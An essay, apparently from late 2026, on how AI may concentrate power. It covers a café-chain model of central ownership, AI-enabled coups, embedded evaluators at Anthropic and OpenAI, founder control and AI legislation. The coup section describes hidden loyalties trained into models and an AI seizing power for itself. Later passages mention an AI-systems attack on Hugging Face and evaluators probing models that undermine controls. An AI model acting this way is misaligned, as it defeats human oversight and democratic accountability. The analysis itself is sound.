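Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés. Everybody in the model makes too little effort, because each gets only part of what it produces. So when the condition holds, central ownership makes all three work harder and raises the total profit. With λ at 1.5, the manager's side looks like this:

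| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the hour earns her if she owns her café | $13 | $19 |
| What it earns her if headquarters owns both | $15 | $15 |
| 1 + 3α | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Does λ exceed it? | Yes | No |

The condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. At α = 0.3, where the condition fails, the manager makes less effort under central ownership but headquarters makes more, and central ownership is still better if headquarters' effort matters much more than hers.

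The table assumes that headquarters can use a café without its manager's knowledge, but Hayek argued that often it can't. If only the manager knows what the neighbourhood likes, and the café is worthless without that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café whose manager hasn't joined. Her hour earns $10 under central ownership, compared with $13 or $19 if she owns the café, and headquarters has no more reason to make an effort than before. Local ownership is then better, however large the coordination gain would be. AI changes this by learning from sales records, messages and recordings what only the manager used to know, so headquarters can use the café without her and the table applies.

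Headquarters also needs to be able to use all that knowledge. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α at 0.1, the right-hand side is about 2.24 if headquarters can follow five of them, 1.40 if it can follow eight, and 1.12 if it can follow all ten. So with λ at 1.5, the condition holds if headquarters can follow at least eight. An area manager can visit only a limited number of cafés to find out what is happening, but an AI can read every café's records each night, so the visits stop and the decisions move to headquarters.

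But AI may also raise α. If it can plan menus, do the accounts and write advertisements, a café manager can do much of what she needed headquarters for. If that raises α from 0.1 to 0.3 while λ stays at 1.5, the condition no longer holds. At Procter & Gamble, one person using AI matched the average quality of a pair, which suggests that α is rising in some kinds of work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can favour local control by giving managers headquarters' know-how, but they still expect central control to win where a business's parts depend heavily on each other. In their formula, each rise of 0.1 in α cancels a rise of 0.3 in λ, but nobody has measured either number for AI.

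### Signs of central control, and what works against it

The best evidence for the model comes from Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain. In the 1980s it built a computer system that gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the chain's co-founder, Debbi Fields: "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987 Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each shop would stock.

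Other cited figures are less direct. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Firms that invest more in information technology also tend to grow, much more in sales than in staff.

Most of this evidence predates capable AI, and big firms can gain on small ones for other reasons, such as mergers or cheap imports. Market shares also don't show who makes the decisions inside a firm, since a huge chain could let its shop managers decide. Mrs. Fields and Walmart did take decisions away from managers, but the model fits them most easily because they sell much the same goods everywhere, so coordination is useful and a manager can do little alone.

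Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that work against central control. People may stay better than AI at physical skills, at reading faces and at rare cases with little data. Some decisions can't wait for headquarters. For example, a radio signal takes minutes to reach a rover on Mars. Competition law can stop firms from merging, licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor, and people may want a human judge even if a machine is as good.

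In their slides for a 2025 workshop, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly answer each of these. They think that betting on lasting human advantages contradicts the workshop's premise of transformative AI, that an economy with some local decisions could still be vastly more centralised than today's, and that legal limits are more a political question than an economic one. That last answer is fair for an economics paper, but politics strongly affects who has influence over AI.

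They are less sure about the objection that AI could help local managers as much as it helps headquarters, answering "maybe" and citing research in which a single AI agent outperformed groups of agents. But the number of agents on a job has little to do with who controls them. For example, one company ran all 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in November.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe two ways central control of the economy could lead to political influence. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and firms whose AI answers people's questions and summarises their news can affect what people hear. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the danger depends more on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account than on centralisation.

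### When a leader needs fewer people

A café manager has some power over headquarters because headquarters needs her, and soldiers and officials have the same kind of power over a ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI more capable than people could remove that power, because a very small group could then take over even an established democracy without persuading many others to help. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, discusses the argument in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

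"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him, and the army or the government might then buy them. Or a few people inside an AI company or a government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anybody else.

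The fewer people a leader needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse. Suppose a president wants to ignore an election result and needs 20 officers and officials to carry out his orders. Each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop him. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI does most of the work and he needs only three people, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%.

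People don't decide independently. An officer is more likely to refuse an order if she knows that others will, and officers find that out by talking, often in person because messages are dangerous. These conversations can spread refusal, but they can also spread obedience if everyone hears that everyone else is going along. Copies of one AI model don't have these conversations, and either all of them refuse or none do.

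The need for other people's cooperation is a restraint worth having even if it doesn't stop every dictator. One objection is that it was never much of a restraint, because dictators have found plenty of soldiers and clerks who would help out of fear, for money or because they agreed. But an officer who would obey an ordinary order from an elected president might still refuse to fire on a crowd or help cancel an election.

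Another reply is that AI could refuse to help people seize power. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 notes that seizing power has usually needed many people's help, and asks Claude to refuse as those people might have, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This could work better than relying on people, because if a model reliably refuses, every copy of it will. But it depends entirely on whoever trains the model, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want independent audits that look for hidden loyalties.

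Another objection is that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it. He would be giving weapons and authority to systems he couldn't easily control, because he would no longer have enough people to stop them. A sensible plotter might be afraid to try. But if he tried anyway, he would make it easier for a badly designed AI to take power for itself.

Finally, a president with loyal AI systems would face other countries, companies and perhaps a parliament with AI systems of their own. This reply depends on how evenly access to the best systems is spread. For that reason, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies give several parties access to their most capable models, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

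The argument also applies to ordinary companies. The Meta employees' petition against having their work recorded matters to Meta only to the extent that Meta needs those employees. If Meta could replace them with AI trained on the recordings, it could more easily ignore the next petition.

### Outsiders with desks at the labs

Both routes to influence lead to the companies that build the most capable AI. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this can't catch problems that arise earlier in development, such as the one behind this year's attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Access had already begun to widen. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct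 access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had allowed.

In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working in its offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions.

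Outside evaluators have already learned things that the public couldn't. In August, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read a private version, which, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

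Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, though it can't veto METR's findings, can remove information it considers sensitive. METR has the right to disclose such removals. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

There are also few evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work behind that assessment at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or more than 2,000 for each full-time evaluator. METR took no payment from the company, which removes one conflict of interest. SE Gyges still doesn't consider METR a real check, because it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic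 compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have a legal right of access that a bank can't revoke.

METR can nevertheless have influence without authority. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR's report on Anthropic alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for new laws against AI that builds more powerful AI. METR therefore affected people outside Anthropic, who have more power over the company than METR does.

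OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

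Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all this but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators access like an employee's. The terms are much narrower. Assessors can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets serious. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

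These terms remove much of what working in the same place normally adds, such as casual questions and chance conversations. An OpenAI engineer worried about a test might mention it to an assessor over lunch, but she may say nothing if she knows the assessor would have to tell the company. Interviews with approved staff will mostly cover what the assessors already know to ask about, but Von Arx values employees because "they help you find your blind spots."

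Being on site is still useful, though more for secrecy than for conversation. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure environment on the company's premises. A company that fears leaks would rather bring the evaluator to the data than send the data out. Better AI may strengthen this reason, because it lets a competitor use a leaked training method sooner.

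### Staff who leave and founders who stay

Employees have access that no evaluator gets, and some of them joined to make AI safer. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

The more a company needs its employees, the more they can restrain it by leaving. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers resign. If the researchers do all the work in equal shares, output falls by 10%. If AI agents do half of the research on their own, output falls by 5%. But if each researcher directs agents that would achieve little without her, output still falls by 10%, and the company loses more with each resignation than it used to because each researcher produces more. Staff therefore have more power while AI complements them than they would if it replaced them, and their threat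 to resign may never be stronger than it is now.

Leaving also hurts everyone who relies on people inside. A worried engineer who resigns can speak more freely, but she soon stops knowing what the company is doing. The evaluators at OpenAI would have fewer people to ask, and the remaining staff would on average care less about safety. The company might have to respond if most safety-minded staff left together, but it would probably just replace them if only a few did.

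Staying or leaving does not change who has the final say. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, and Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes who will control it afterwards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

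Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without giving up any control. In an ordinary company, founders who did this would lose most of their votes. The Anthropic founders' special vote ends only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can change if the company amends its rules.

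This control doesn't depend on how much time the founders spend with anyone. An investor who has dinner with them every week has no more votes than one who has never met them, and neither would gain votes if AI made meeting in person more valuable. But concentrated legal control makes a few people much more important to meet. Someone who wants Anthropic to delay a model can't outvote the founders and directors, so they have to persuade one of them or someone they listen to. If hundreds of shareholders had real votes, a published argument might be more effective than a private meeting.

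AI could also strengthen founders' control over their companies. The founders of an ordinary large company have the legal right to make final decisions, but they need thousands of employees to carry them out, and those employees can delay, object or resign. If AI agents do more of the work, founders will need less cooperation from employees to carry out their decisions.

### Open models, laws and published rules

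*Open-weight* models spread influence to people who will never meet a founder, because anybody can download, run and modify them without the developer's approval. In the café model, open weights raise α because a manager can use the AI whether or not headquarters agrees.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best closed models can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as a model three months behind, and about 3.2 times as long as a model six months behind. This conversion is rough because the two measures use different tests.

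Open models make it harder for a single group to have capable AI to itself, but they only partly address the worry about exclusive access. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and running a thousand agents takes far more computers than most people can afford. Open models also give their users no say in what the leading companies build next. Their developers can stop publishing them at any time, although nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Open models spread dangerous uses as well as useful ones.

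Legislation reaches further, since it can bind even a company whose founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a voter in Ohio has the same vote as one in San Francisco. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law. Anthropic had been privately circulating its own draft bill in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After Politico published the draft, safety advocates objected, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite a part that would have overridden some state laws.

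Voters can't object to a bill they haven't seen, so the stage before a bill is published favours people with access to lawmakers. In September a committee of the House of Representatives held a briefing on AI systems escaping control, and met with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes. It makes sense to ask the people who know most, but it also means that the companies help explain the problem to the officials who might regulate them. If in-person contact becomes more valuable, such briefings would give the companies a greater advantage over critics who can only send letters. Publishing drafts early and taking written comments would reduce that advantage, and AI could help officials read thousands of comments that they would otherwise ignore.

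A company's published rules give outsiders less power than a law does, because the company can change them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more capable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives an Anthropic insider's personal views, points out that the company could always revise the policy, although people easily got the impression that it was binding. Still, published rules give critics a definite standard to hold the company to. For example, METR could conclude that Anthropic might have crossed an early-warning threshold only because Anthropic had set one.

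METR also needed private data to see how close the company was to the threshold. A published threshold and access to the measurements are each of little use without the other. Anthropic can currently withdraw the access and revise the standard. According to EconoTimes, it plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence. If a law guaranteed that access, an evaluator could publish an unwelcome finding without risking her place inside the company.
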